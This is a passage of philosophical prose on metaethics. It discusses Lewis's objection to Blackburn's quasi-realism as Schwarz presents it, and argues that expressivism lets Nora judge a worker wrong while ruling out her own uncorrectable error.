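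Blackburn could use the same point against a different objection from Lewis. Schwarz explains in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism* that some objectivists believe in properties that we can detect and that inevitably make us favour or oppose whatever has them. Quasi-realists want to say that we can recognise when an act is wrong, and that anyone who does will oppose it. This seems to commit them to the objectivist's claim, which they think is false, so Lewis concluded that they could only pretend to believe it. Blackburn replied that he wants to vindicate ordinary moral practice, not mistaken philosophical theories about it. Schwarz doubts that anyone can easily separate the two. The thought that our whole species might be beyond correction illustrates the difficulty, because it sounds like ordinary humility but is also a claim about how moral truth relates to every human mind.

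The intuition is probably better evidence about other people's errors than about our own. We often judge that others are mistaken, and we don't withdraw the judgment when we learn that they can't be persuaded. That practice conflicts with a theory on which the worker can't be wrong once she has thought everything through. It fits expressivism, which allows Nora to say that the worker is wrong. Expressivism excludes only the possibility that Nora is wrong in a way that no change she could endorse would correct, and the way people ordinarily talk is very little evidence about whether such an error is possible.
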